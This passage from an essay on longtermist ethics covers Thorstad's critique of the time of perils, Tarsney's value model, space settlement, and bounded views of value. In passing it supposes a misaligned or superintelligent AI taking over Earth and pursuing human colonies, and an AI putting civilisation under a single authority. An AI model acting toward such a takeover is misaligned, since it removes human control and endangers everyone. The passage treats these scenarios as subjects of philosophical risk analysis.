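| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die during that year even after surviving the weekend, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

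For a safety programme to be worth 20*v*, the danger must pass within about a century, and the risk must fall 200-fold and stay that low for an average of 100,000 years. To have a good chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century. But people who think the risk is high today usually argue that new technology has made us more destructive. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so for the risk to fall this far, something would have to make us much better at controlling it.

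Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they do not explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so much or so soon. Many people already live in countries with at least 5% of the world's population. If all countries acted as one, they would protect at most twenty times as many people as such a country does now. On Thorstad's reasoning, this would make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge, but the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. This comparison is rough, because a modest increase in concern could be enough to secure a treaty that removes most of a danger, though nobody has shown that it would.

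Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument based on wealth. As people become richer, further consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to devote more of their work and research to safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption increases the risk and safety work reduces it. The risk may rise for several centuries, but if society divides its resources between consumption and safety in the best way, the risk can then fall towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

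Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has two main doubts. First, the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and misaligned AI, come from technology rather than consumption, and safety research can create dangers too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. Second, he doubts that societies would divide their resources in the best way, since each country gets only part of the benefit of making the world safer and so has a reason to leave the work to others.

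Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every danger. If AI did this, extinction risk could fall very quickly. But such an authority could also be the permanent world government that Hanson fears, and humanity would then gain the value of survival but lose the added value of expansion.

### Three corrections to published estimates

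Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high because they leave out factors such as the continuing risk of extinction.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Thorstad therefore objects to Bostrom's estimate that reducing extinction risk by 10^-8 would save a hundred million lives. If we can affect only this century's risk, and the risk is 20% in every century, then surviving this one is worth an average of five billion lives at Bostrom's assumed population of one billion, and the same reduction would save 50 lives. We also have little power to make later generations keep the risk low. If the target were one in a million per century, a single generation that ran a one-in-ten risk would take on as much risk as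 the target allows over 100,000 centuries.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. But even if humanity escaped a biological catastrophe, it could still die out from another cause. The table shows the cost of each year of life saved, using the most favourable figure from each of their three ways of estimating biological risk.

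| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With a total risk of 20% per century | If the programme also affects only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | about $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | about $60,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. All three original estimates are lower than that, but none of the fully corrected ones are. If the total risk were 1% per century instead of 20%, the cost in the middle row would be $18 if the programme reduced biological risk in every century, and about $1,800 if it reduced it only in this century.

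The third mistake is to assume, as the large estimates do, that humanity will fill the available room. Most demographers expect the population to decline. Geruso and Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The philosopher Will MacAskill has described a future on Earth with 5 × 10^16 people, about two million times as many.

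We cannot multiply these corrections together, because they overlap. If humanity will probably die out within a few centuries, a population decline after that makes little difference. The third correction is the least certain over long periods. Groups with high fertility might eventually reverse the decline, as they might in Dougan's projection. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling fast even in those groups, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. This is good evidence about the next few generations, but much weaker evidence about the next million years. The projections also leave out digital minds, which might copy themselves whenever they had enough computing power.

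### Allowing for uncertainty about the risk

The obvious reply to Thorstad is that we don't know the risk in later centuries, and it could be very low. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

Uncertainty about the risk of extinction raises the expected value of the future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%. The average risk is about 10%, and a future with a constant risk of 10% would be worth only 9*v*. But the two possible futures are worth 4*v* and 999*v*, which average about 500*v*. Tarsney points out that uncertainty has the same effect as a falling risk, because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along. In this example,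 the expected risk falls from about 10% in the first century to about 2% after ten centuries of survival and about 0.3% after twenty.

It doesn't follow that safety work is worth any more. If the risk is constant over time, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.1*v* whether the risk is high or low, so the average gain is also 0.1*v*. Safety work gains more only if the risk could be high now and low later.

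Defenders of safety work therefore argue that this possibility deserves some weight even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to one in a million after this century. In the second case, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20,000*v*, so the average gain is about 2,000*v*. If the chance of such a fall were only one in a thousand, the average gain would still be about 20*v*, or 200 times the answer from the simple model.

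The reply succeeds against anyone who treats the simple model as certain. Thorstad's objections make a large and lasting fall in risk doubtful, but they don't make it a one-in-a-billion possibility. Still, the reply means that the case for preventing extinction must now include some reason to think humanity could become extraordinarily safe, as well as evidence that the danger is great today. The smaller the chance of such safety, the more open the case is to the charge of fanaticism.

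Defenders add that a civilisation might create enormous value even if it lasted only 10,000 years, for example by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. That would make *v* much larger in later centuries. This argument does not depend on a very long future, but humanity would still have to survive until it could build such minds.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney asks how safe the distant future would have to be for $1 million spent on preventing extinction to do more good than the same money spent on public health, which would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. In the model, which begins a thousand years from now, two kinds of event can end the effect of having saved humanity. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we saved, or another civilisation might have appeared in its place if we had died out. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen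 at a constant rate *r* per year.

If humanity expands, the value of the safety spending is

*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

- *p* is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.
- *v*ₑ is the value of life on Earth per year, and *v*ₛ is the value per year of each settled star.
- *n*(*t*) is the number of stars within reach of the settlers after *t* years, which grows roughly with the cube of time while they remain in our galaxy.
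- e^(−*rt*) is the chance that nothing has yet erased the effect.

Tarsney chooses mostly cautious values. If all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, then $1 million would buy about two trillionths of that work and raise the chance by *p* = 2 × 10^-14. The model values life on Earth at six billion healthy years per year and adds 300 million for the average star settled. It assumes that settlers set out in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. If humanity stays on Earth, the model excludes the value that settling other stars would add.

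The table converts Tarsney's results into years of healthy life gained for $1 million.

| Chance per year that the effect disappears | If humanity expands | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 330 million | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 470 billion | 120 |

Without expansion, making the future ten times as safe makes saving humanity ten times as valuable, because the benefits last ten times as long. With expansion, saving humanity can become 10,000 times as valuable, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long also fills a thousand times the volume. When the risk is high, expansion adds almost nothing, because something will probably wipe out the benefits before the settlers get far.

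In the published version, if humanity expands into space, the safety spending does more good than public health when *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or about one in 80 million. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of Tarsney's paper, shows how much this second threshold depends on the cautious assumptions. If $1 million lowered near-term risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation on Earth were worth a hundred times as much as today's, the threshold would rise to 0.006 per year, or about 45% per century.

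Thorstad thinks Tarsney assumes that settlement spreads too fast, because people who have just reached an empty planet with plentiful resources have little reason to leave. If each colony took a thousand years to become crowded, and the next star were five light years away, settlement would spread at about 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold with expansion would then fall from 1.3% to about 0.15% per century. Thorstad notes that many people put today's risk far higher than either figure. But Tarsney's *r* applies only after the next thousand years, so someone could believe that this century is extremely dangerous and still expect *r* to be below the threshold.

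Small chances of a vast future can also decide the result. In an example from Thornley, humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding. If it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is no more than one in a million per year, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10^25 lives at a time. Together these chances come to about one in a trillion, but they make the safety spending over a hundred billion times as valuable as public health. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future is strong for people who accept such reasoning, and uncertain for those who don't.

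### Whether settlements make civilisation safer

Expansion might itself reduce the risk of extinction. A civilisation on one planet can die in a single disaster, but spreading to a hundred planets seems to raise the number of disasters needed to a hundred. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to travel in space simply to stay alive.

If this is right, expansion could be valuable even if it added no people. Suppose the extinction risk is 1% per century at home and 0.1% for a civilisation spread over many stars, and each century is worth *v* in both cases. The future would be worth 99*v* at home and 999*v* with expansion, so greater safety alone would add 900*v*. But if expansion raised the risk to 2%, the future would be worth only 49*v*, and the value of each century would have to double to make up for it.

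How much settlements reduce the risk of extinction depends on whether the same danger can reach them all. Imagine ten settlements that each have a 10% chance of dying out in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, the total risk of extinction is about 1%, and building a hundred more settlements would hardly change it.

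Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so the risks they pose to each planet are close to independent. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, and total risk at one in six, so eliminating natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. A colony on another planet would also escape climate change on Earth, but Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at only one in a thousand.

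Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from human technology, and Thorstad doubts that nearby colonies would offer much protection against it. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably send it to Mars as well. A superintelligent AI that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to leave a few Martian colonists alone.

Distance would give more protection to colonies around other stars. If a hostile AI left the Earth at half the speed of light for a colony 100 light years away, a radio warning would arrive 100 years before the AI. The colony could use that time to prepare, though it might still lose. But humanity is unlikely to have many such colonies for thousands of years, so they cannot end the time of perils soon. A few dangers would allow no warning. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the nature of empty space that would spread at almost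 the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Settlement therefore protects a civilisation best from the dangers that are already smallest. It could reduce the other dangers in the very long run, but humanity has to survive them without that protection until then.

### Whether settlements would fight

Torres argued in 2018 that colonising space would make us less safe. Settlers on different worlds would evolve or redesign themselves into many species, with different minds, politics and religions. They would live too far apart for a common government to keep the peace. Everyone would live in fear of attack and wars would break out repeatedly, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected among people without a ruler. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies.

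The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that this assumes our descendants will keep the habits of animals. Natural selection made humans aggressive and protective of their territory and relatives. Digital beings that could copy themselves freely would have no genes to pass on and few natural enemies, so they might not have these instincts.

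This is possible, but it assumes more than Ćirković acknowledges. Selection could continue without genes if the groups that copied themselves and spread most eagerly came to outnumber the rest. If selection did stop, we would have less reason to expect expansion, because Hanson's prediction that civilisations will spread depends on competition.

Ćirković is more convincing about the practical difficulties of war. An army would need years or centuries to reach another star, and the defenders would be fighting at home with all their resources around them. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. The attackers could also find similar resources at billions of undefended stars. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by pulling all its stars apart would need more energy than the entire mass of 3,000 Suns could provide, and the stars would take at least ten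 million years to drift apart.

These points make wars of plunder unlikely, but Torres also worries about wars started out of fear. A colony might attack a neighbour because it expected the neighbour to attack first, however many empty stars there were. But a war between two colonies might not threaten the others. To raise the risk of extinction, wars would have to spread to nearly every settlement or involve weapons that could reach that many. Frequent smaller wars would instead reduce the value of each century.

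Ćirković adds that people could become just as diverse on Earth, where their enemies would be much easier to reach. Torres's argument would then count against diversity everywhere and might seem to justify a repressive government on Earth. The argument is also much weaker for Mars than for distant galaxies, because messages between planets take only minutes or hours.

The early stages of expansion could be dangerous in a more ordinary way. Miners who could move asteroids could also aim them at the Earth, at a time when a colony on Mars would probably still need the Earth to survive.

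Natural disasters are a good reason to leave the solar system eventually, but hardly a reason to hurry. Ćirković's main argument for leaving is that they would otherwise kill us long before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if every asteroid like the one blamed for the end of the dinosaurs were sure to kill everyone, humanity would last about 100 million years on average, a tenth of the time the Earth has left. The risk would be only one in a million per century, far lower than even the lowest later risk in Thorstad's examples.

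## What follows if value levels off as civilisation grows

On the total view, the billionth happy galaxy is worth exactly as much as the first. Many people find that hard to believe. If everyone in a society already has a wonderful life, adding a billion more societies like it would make things better, but perhaps nowhere near a billion times better. On a bounded value view, value approaches an upper limit as total welfare grows. A long and happy future near home could then have most of the value any future could have, even if nearly all of the reachable universe stayed empty.

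### A limit on value

*Beyond Existential Risk* defines a simple version called bounded total utilitarianism. Let *W* be the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in a given outcome. The value of the outcome is

*V* = *f*(*W*),

where *f* always rises as *W* rises but never goes above a fixed limit. On the total view, *V* is simply *W*.

Because *f* always rises, the two views rank guaranteed outcomes the same way. They disagree about gambles, since *f* determines how much of a good future is worth risking for the chance of a larger one.

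Common-sense utopia is an imagined future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill has also suggested that such a society within the solar system might already be more than halfway from zero to the limit on value.

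One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens towards 1. If we measure welfare in units of one solar-system utopia, that utopia has a value of tanh(1), or about 0.76. Filling the whole reachable universe would raise the value to almost exactly 1, so expansion adds at most 0.24.

Suppose that an attempt to expand has a probability *p* of destroying civilisation. Its expected value is at most 1 − *p*, so it is worth risking the utopia only if *p* is below 0.24. On the total view, almost any risk would be worth taking. With room for 10^22 such utopias, an attempt with a 99.9999% chance of killing everyone would still have an expected value of 10^16 utopias.

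The first few stars provide nearly all of the gain. A second star system raises the value from 0.76 to 0.96, a third raises it to 0.995, and all the others together add the last 0.005.

These figures assume that value levels off at about the scale of one solar-system utopia. If it levels off at a different scale *K*, the value is tanh(*W*/*K*), and the balance changes. The last column also gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking to expand.

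| Welfare of the utopia at home, as a multiple of *K* | Value of survival | Most that expansion can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

It matters that value has a limit, not just that it grows more and more slowly. If value were the natural logarithm of 1 + *W*, the solar-system utopia would be worth 0.69 and the full reachable universe about 51. Someone who held that view would accept a 98% risk of extinction in order to expand.

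The advantage of safety programmes over launch programmes depends on where the limit lies. With the same chances as in the earlier example, but values of 0.76 for survival and 0.24 for expansion, raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points adds 0.088, while raising the chance of expansion by ten points adds 0.019. The gain in survival is then worth only four to five times as much as the equal gain in expansion.

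It can even be worth accepting a worse society in return for safety. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian rule would make all later civilisation 5% worse. On the total view this is worse than having no world government, since it keeps 95% of the possible welfare instead of an average of 99%. But suppose the 5% is a loss of welfare, and the future would otherwise contain three solar-system utopias. The tanh function then gives a value of 0.993 with the world government and an average of 0.985 without it.

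### The case for a limit

The best-known argument for a limit comes from the St Petersburg gamble. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected prize (half of two, a quarter of four, an eighth of eight), and there are infinitely many possibilities. On the total view, the gamble is therefore better than any guaranteed finite number of lives, although it will probably produce fewer than ten. If value stopped rising at a million lives, the gamble would be worth only about 21 lives.

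*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a similar problem without infinite sums. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance of working again 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

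Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- It is *reckless*: for any guaranteed good, there is some larger prize that would be worth trading it for, however tiny the chance of winning.
- It is *timid*: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- It is *non-transitive*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

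Someone who maximises expected value is timid exactly when they believe that value has an upper limit. Suppose that the value of *x* more years is *x*/(*x* + 100), so that a hundred years is worth half the maximum. The man should then accept five exchanges and stop with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. He should refuse the sixth however many years the devil adds, because even the maximum value would not make up for the extra 0.1% risk.

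That refusal is strange, but much less alarming than giving up one's life for a one in 10^21 chance. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods, so the paradox is a reason to consider a limit on value but doesn't show that there is one.

Someone could also keep the total view and refuse such gambles on other grounds, such as ignoring very small probabilities or holding that it is wrong to take enormous risks with other people's lives. But these rules do less to reduce the added value of expansion. If survivors have a 50% chance of filling the reachable universe, that chance is too large to ignore, and expansion still accounts for nearly all the expected value of survival.

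### Whether distant populations should matter

The main objection to a limit on value is that it makes the value of our actions depend on people we can't affect. If value depends on all the welfare that ever exists anywhere, each happy life adds less when there are already many others. With the tanh function, our solar-system utopia adds 0.76 to an otherwise empty universe. If one similar utopia has already existed elsewhere, ours adds only 0.20, and if there have been ten, it adds less than four billionths.

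It seems absurd to have to study ancient history or count alien civilisations before deciding how bad human extinction would be. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argues that even if there had been a holocaust on each of a hundred thousand other planets, ours would have added just as much suffering to the total. What matters is the difference our actions make, however small it is relative to the whole.

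MacAskill and Assadi use the same dependence to argue that a limit on value may change little in practice. If the background population, meaning everyone who exists regardless of what we do, is very large, we can change the total welfare of the universe only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve relating value to welfare is almost a straight line, so someone with a bounded view should act much like someone with an unbounded one.

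This is true of some functions but not of others. Suppose we can either keep one solar-system utopia or risk it on an attempt to settle a thousand star systems. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking under two functions that both level off at the scale of one utopia.

| Background welfare, in solar-system utopias | *x*/(*x* + 1) | tanh(*x*) | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 99.9% |
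| 10 | 91.6% | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 13.5% | 99.9% |

With *x*/(*x* + *K*), the argument works. A civilisation of size *N* adds

*KN* / ((*B* + *K*)(*B* + *N* + *K*))

to a background of size *B*. When *B* is much larger than *N*, the second bracket hardly depends on *N*, so doubling the civilisation almost doubles the value it adds.

With tanh, a large background makes us more cautious. The curve flattens so quickly that the value added is close to

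2e^(−2*B*/*K*) × (1 − e^(−2*N*/*K*)).

A larger background *B* shrinks every gain by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the gains compare. Whatever the size of *B*, the curve looks straight only if *N* is small compared with *K*. But then a solar-system utopia would be far from the limit, and the view would lose much of its intuitive appeal.

The tanh function also makes gains far larger in an almost empty universe than in one with a large background. Oddly, even a one-in-a-million chance of living in an almost empty universe could therefore determine what someone should do if they don't know how large the background is.

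A large background population can still matter a great deal on other views. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* for average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by its average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred billion people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average is 2 in the first case and about 1.45 in the second, so it is better to help the existing people. But if there are also a trillion beings with welfare 0, the averages are about 0.02 and 0.14, so it is better to add the new people.

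Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least much larger than the present human population, since billions of mammals and trillions of vertebrates have been alive at any recent time. They show that several such views agree with a view that adds up individual values once the background is large enough, though how large can depend on the options. For *x*/(*x* + *K*) to match the total view about settling the entire reachable universe, the background would have to be far larger than the population of a civilisation that filled that universe. Earth's past population would be far too small, though populations in regions beyond our reach might be large enough.

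### If badness has no limit

A limit on goodness seems much more plausible than a limit on badness. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the resources of the whole solar system support a huge number of beings living very long lives of excruciating suffering. We could let this happen, or use a technology that might painlessly end civilisation first. If the technology fails, the hell will be ten times as large.

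If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing the hell. (The paper says the chance must be below 10%, which confuses the probability of success with that of failure.) But if badness levelled off as goodness does in the tanh example, a 24% chance would be enough, even if failure made the hell a billion times as large. That seems to allow far too much risk of creating more suffering. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that badness has a limit, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad.

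If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, survival itself may be bad on average, a problem Forethought calls a "nasty asymmetry". The best possible future would have a value of about 1, while the worst, with suffering filling all 10^22 star systems, would have a value of about −10^22. Even if every other future were as good as possible, survival would be bad on average if the worst had more than about a one in 10^22 chance of happening. Nobody could reasonably be that sure it won't happen. On the total view, the best and worst futures are similar in scale, so survival is good on average as long as the best is sufficiently more likely.

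The danger comes almost entirely from expansion. If survivors never left the solar system, the worst outcome would be worth about −1 in the same units. If the only other possible outcome were a utopia worth 0.76, survival would be good on average as long as the chance of the worst outcome was below about 43%. Expansion adds at most 0.24 to the value of a good future but multiplies the possible loss by 10^22.

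Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has a very strong reason to oppose expansion. Survival would still be dangerous, because a later generation might expand and create the worst future even if the present one forbids it. For survival to be worth the risk, the chance of that would also have to be below about one in 10^22. Extinction might not remove the danger either, because an alien civilisation could settle the same region and do something worse with it.

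This is a serious problem for anyone who adopts a limit on goodness to escape fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an enormous evil can still determine what they should do, even though a tiny chance of an enormous good no longer can. Limiting badness too would solve the problem, but they would then have to accept that making an already vast hell larger hardly matters.

### Easygoing and fussy views

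MacAskill and Moorhouse examine bounded views more systematically in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They compare futures with a *best feasible future*, the kind humanity would get if things went better than in 99.99% of possibilities. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is *mostly great* if its value is above 0.5, so a guarantee of it is better than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

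"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view *easygoing* if it rates many of the futures that might follow survival as mostly great, and *fussy* if it rates very few that way. To keep this comparison fair, the paper leaves out futures in which people try harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. It finds that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

| View | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
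| Value has no limit and grows in proportion to resources | Fussy | Civilisation must use most of the reachable universe, in nearly the best way. The Milky Way alone would provide only one 20-billionth of the possible value. |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Fussy | Humanity's contribution is so small that the curve is nearly straight. |
| The difference humanity makes has a high limit | Fussy | The curve is again nearly straight over the range humanity could reach. |
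| The difference humanity makes has a low limit, and goods and bads count separately | Fussy | A tiny proportion of bads is enough to ruin a very large future. |
| The difference humanity makes has a low limit, and goods and bads count together | Easygoing | A large surplus of goods brings the future close to the limit, even with many bads in it. |

The second verdict depends on the shape of the curve, as the tanh example shows. It is right for *x*/(*x* + *K*) but wrong for a function that flattens as quickly as tanh.

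The last three views avoid the problem of distant populations by applying the limit only to what humanity adds. But this can lead us to choose a plan that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have created 0 or 10 units of welfare. A safe plan adds 1 unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 11. A bold plan adds 12 units if the aliens created none, but removes 8 if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 12 or 2. The bold plan is better for the universe, since an equal chance of 2 or 12 is better than an equal chance of 1 or 11. Yet if we apply tanh to the difference humanity makes, the safe plan is worth 0.76 and the bold one about 0.

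Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad. To count them separately, we apply the curve to each and then subtract, which gives tanh(*g*) − tanh(*b*). To count them together, we subtract before applying the curve, which gives tanh(*g* − *b*). The next table shows the results for a civilisation that turns 99% of its resources into goods and 1% into bads.

| Star systems settled | Separately | Together |
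|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 0 | 1.00 |

If we count goods and bads separately, the best size for this civilisation is about three star systems. Beyond that, the value of its goods is close to its limit, but the disvalue of its bads can still grow a lot. Even if only one part in 10^22 of its resources went to bads, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe would have a value of 0.24, compared with 0.76 for one that stayed at home. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

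Counting goods and bads together removes this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of misery were balanced by just enough galaxies of happiness, the total value would be zero, and adding one solar-system utopia would raise it to 0.76. It is hard to believe that such a small addition could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Forethought adds that if badness has no low limit, this view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

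However, a fussy view need not support expansion. On the total view, a future confined to the solar system falls short because it is too small, but if goods and bads count separately, a future that spreads to other stars may fall short because it contains too much suffering. People who hold these two views could agree that most futures waste most of their potential and still disagree about whether to leave the solar system.

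### If we don't know which view is right

Few people are certain that value has a limit or that it doesn't. *No Easy Eutopia* considers someone who thinks three views equally likely and gives the possible futures these values:

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits on goodness and badness | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
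| Limit on goodness only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

With these numbers, the average value of Common-sense utopia is 0.53. It would be worth giving up for a 54% chance of the best feasible future, even if the other 46% was extinction.

But these numbers depend on treating the difference between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against fixing the scale this way. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who always gave the best feasible future a value of 1 would then have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about anything of a known size. It would be odd to take that view less seriously because there turned out to be more room for happy people.

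They suggest instead looking for outcomes that are equally important under different views. Every extra bad counts in full under both the unlimited view and the view that limits only goodness, so the worst feasible future should have the same value under both. This requires multiplying everything in the first row by 10,000. The other rows can stay as they are, because good futures already have the same value under the two views that limit goodness.

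The choice of scale can reverse a decision between two plans. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of leading to Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. On the first scale, the cautious plan is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction. On the second scale, the cautious plan is worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667.

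MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which scale is right. They find it more plausible that good futures matter most on the unlimited view. If so, even moderate belief in that view can make expansion very valuable. But the second scale guarantees this result by giving the unlimited view 10,000 times as much influence over good futures as either of the others.

### Whether our universe is large enough to bargain for

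Another way to divide influence between moral views is to imagine them bargaining. The computer engineer Wei Dai used this idea in 2014 to argue that even someone drawn to the total view might have reason to care little about filling our universe, because it may be too small.

Wei Dai imagines a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares only about herself. They think it equally likely that the universe can support an unimaginably large amount of computation or only about 10^120 operations. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 on average. The deal suits Tom too, because money can do far more good in a large universe. If the small universe had room for 10^35 lives and the large one for 10^60, and each dollar secured the same fraction of them, Tom would expect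 to gain 10^24 times as much as he gave up.

The best current estimates suggest we live in the small universe, so Tom would now have to pay. Wei Dai applies the same reasoning to a single person who is unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom and Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Before learning the size of the universe, the total utilitarian delegates would have traded their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. In our universe, delegates who don't care about Bostrom's "astronomical waste" would therefore control the parliament.

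Nobody made this deal, so it has force only for someone who thinks we should keep the agreements we would have made before we knew our situation, as updateless decision theory can recommend. The argument also seems to prove too much, because the inhabitants of a universe of any size could have imagined a larger one and promised their votes to it. Total utilitarians might then have to give up their influence almost everywhere. Wei Dai accepts that this might be a reason to doubt the moral parliament instead.

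The sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018), considers whether total utilitarians could find something more valuable than our universe to care about. We might be living in a simulation run in a far larger universe. Our descendants might leave it by exploiting a flaw in the computer or by manipulating whoever runs it. The simulators might let them out from kindness, or because they wanted someone to talk to. Even without leaving, our descendants might affect events in larger universes if beings there based their decisions on predictions of what we would do.

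In a 2026 discussion of *How big is the cosmic endowment*, one reader agreed that the number of possible future lives does not settle how much we should care about them, but said that possibilities like these still make the expected stakes high.

These possibilities are extremely speculative, and Wei Dai is unsure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. For now, Wei Dai asks only that we reach a position where we could work out what to do about them. No experiment could correct a mistake about how to value other universes, so the priority would be to become much better at philosophy. Wei Dai therefore wants advanced AI to share its users' values and also be able to correct their philosophical errors.

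For a total utilitarian, this would be a further reason to survive, but a reason to expand only if the search needed more computing power than the solar system could provide. Someone who thinks value levels off at the scale of one happy solar system has much less to gain from it, since even an infinitely large universe could add only the last 0.24.

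## What is lost if other civilisations would use the same resources

If humanity never leaves the solar system, another civilisation might settle the stars we could have reached. Human expansion would then change who uses those stars and what they do there, but somebody would use them either way.

Suppose a distant galaxy would be worth 100 units if humans settled it. If it would otherwise stay empty, settling it adds 100 units. If aliens would have settled it and produced 90, humans add only 10. If the aliens would have filled it with suffering worth −50, humans add 150. On the total view, the average value that humans add per galaxy is

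*h* − *f* × *a*,

where *h* is the value of a galaxy that humans settle, *a* is the value of one that aliens settle, and *f* is the share of our galaxies that aliens would otherwise use.

Raising *h* by one unit adds one unit per galaxy, whatever *f* is. The presence of other civilisations therefore weakens the case for ensuring that humanity survives to expand, but not the case for ensuring that it uses the galaxies well.

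### When we would meet other civilisations

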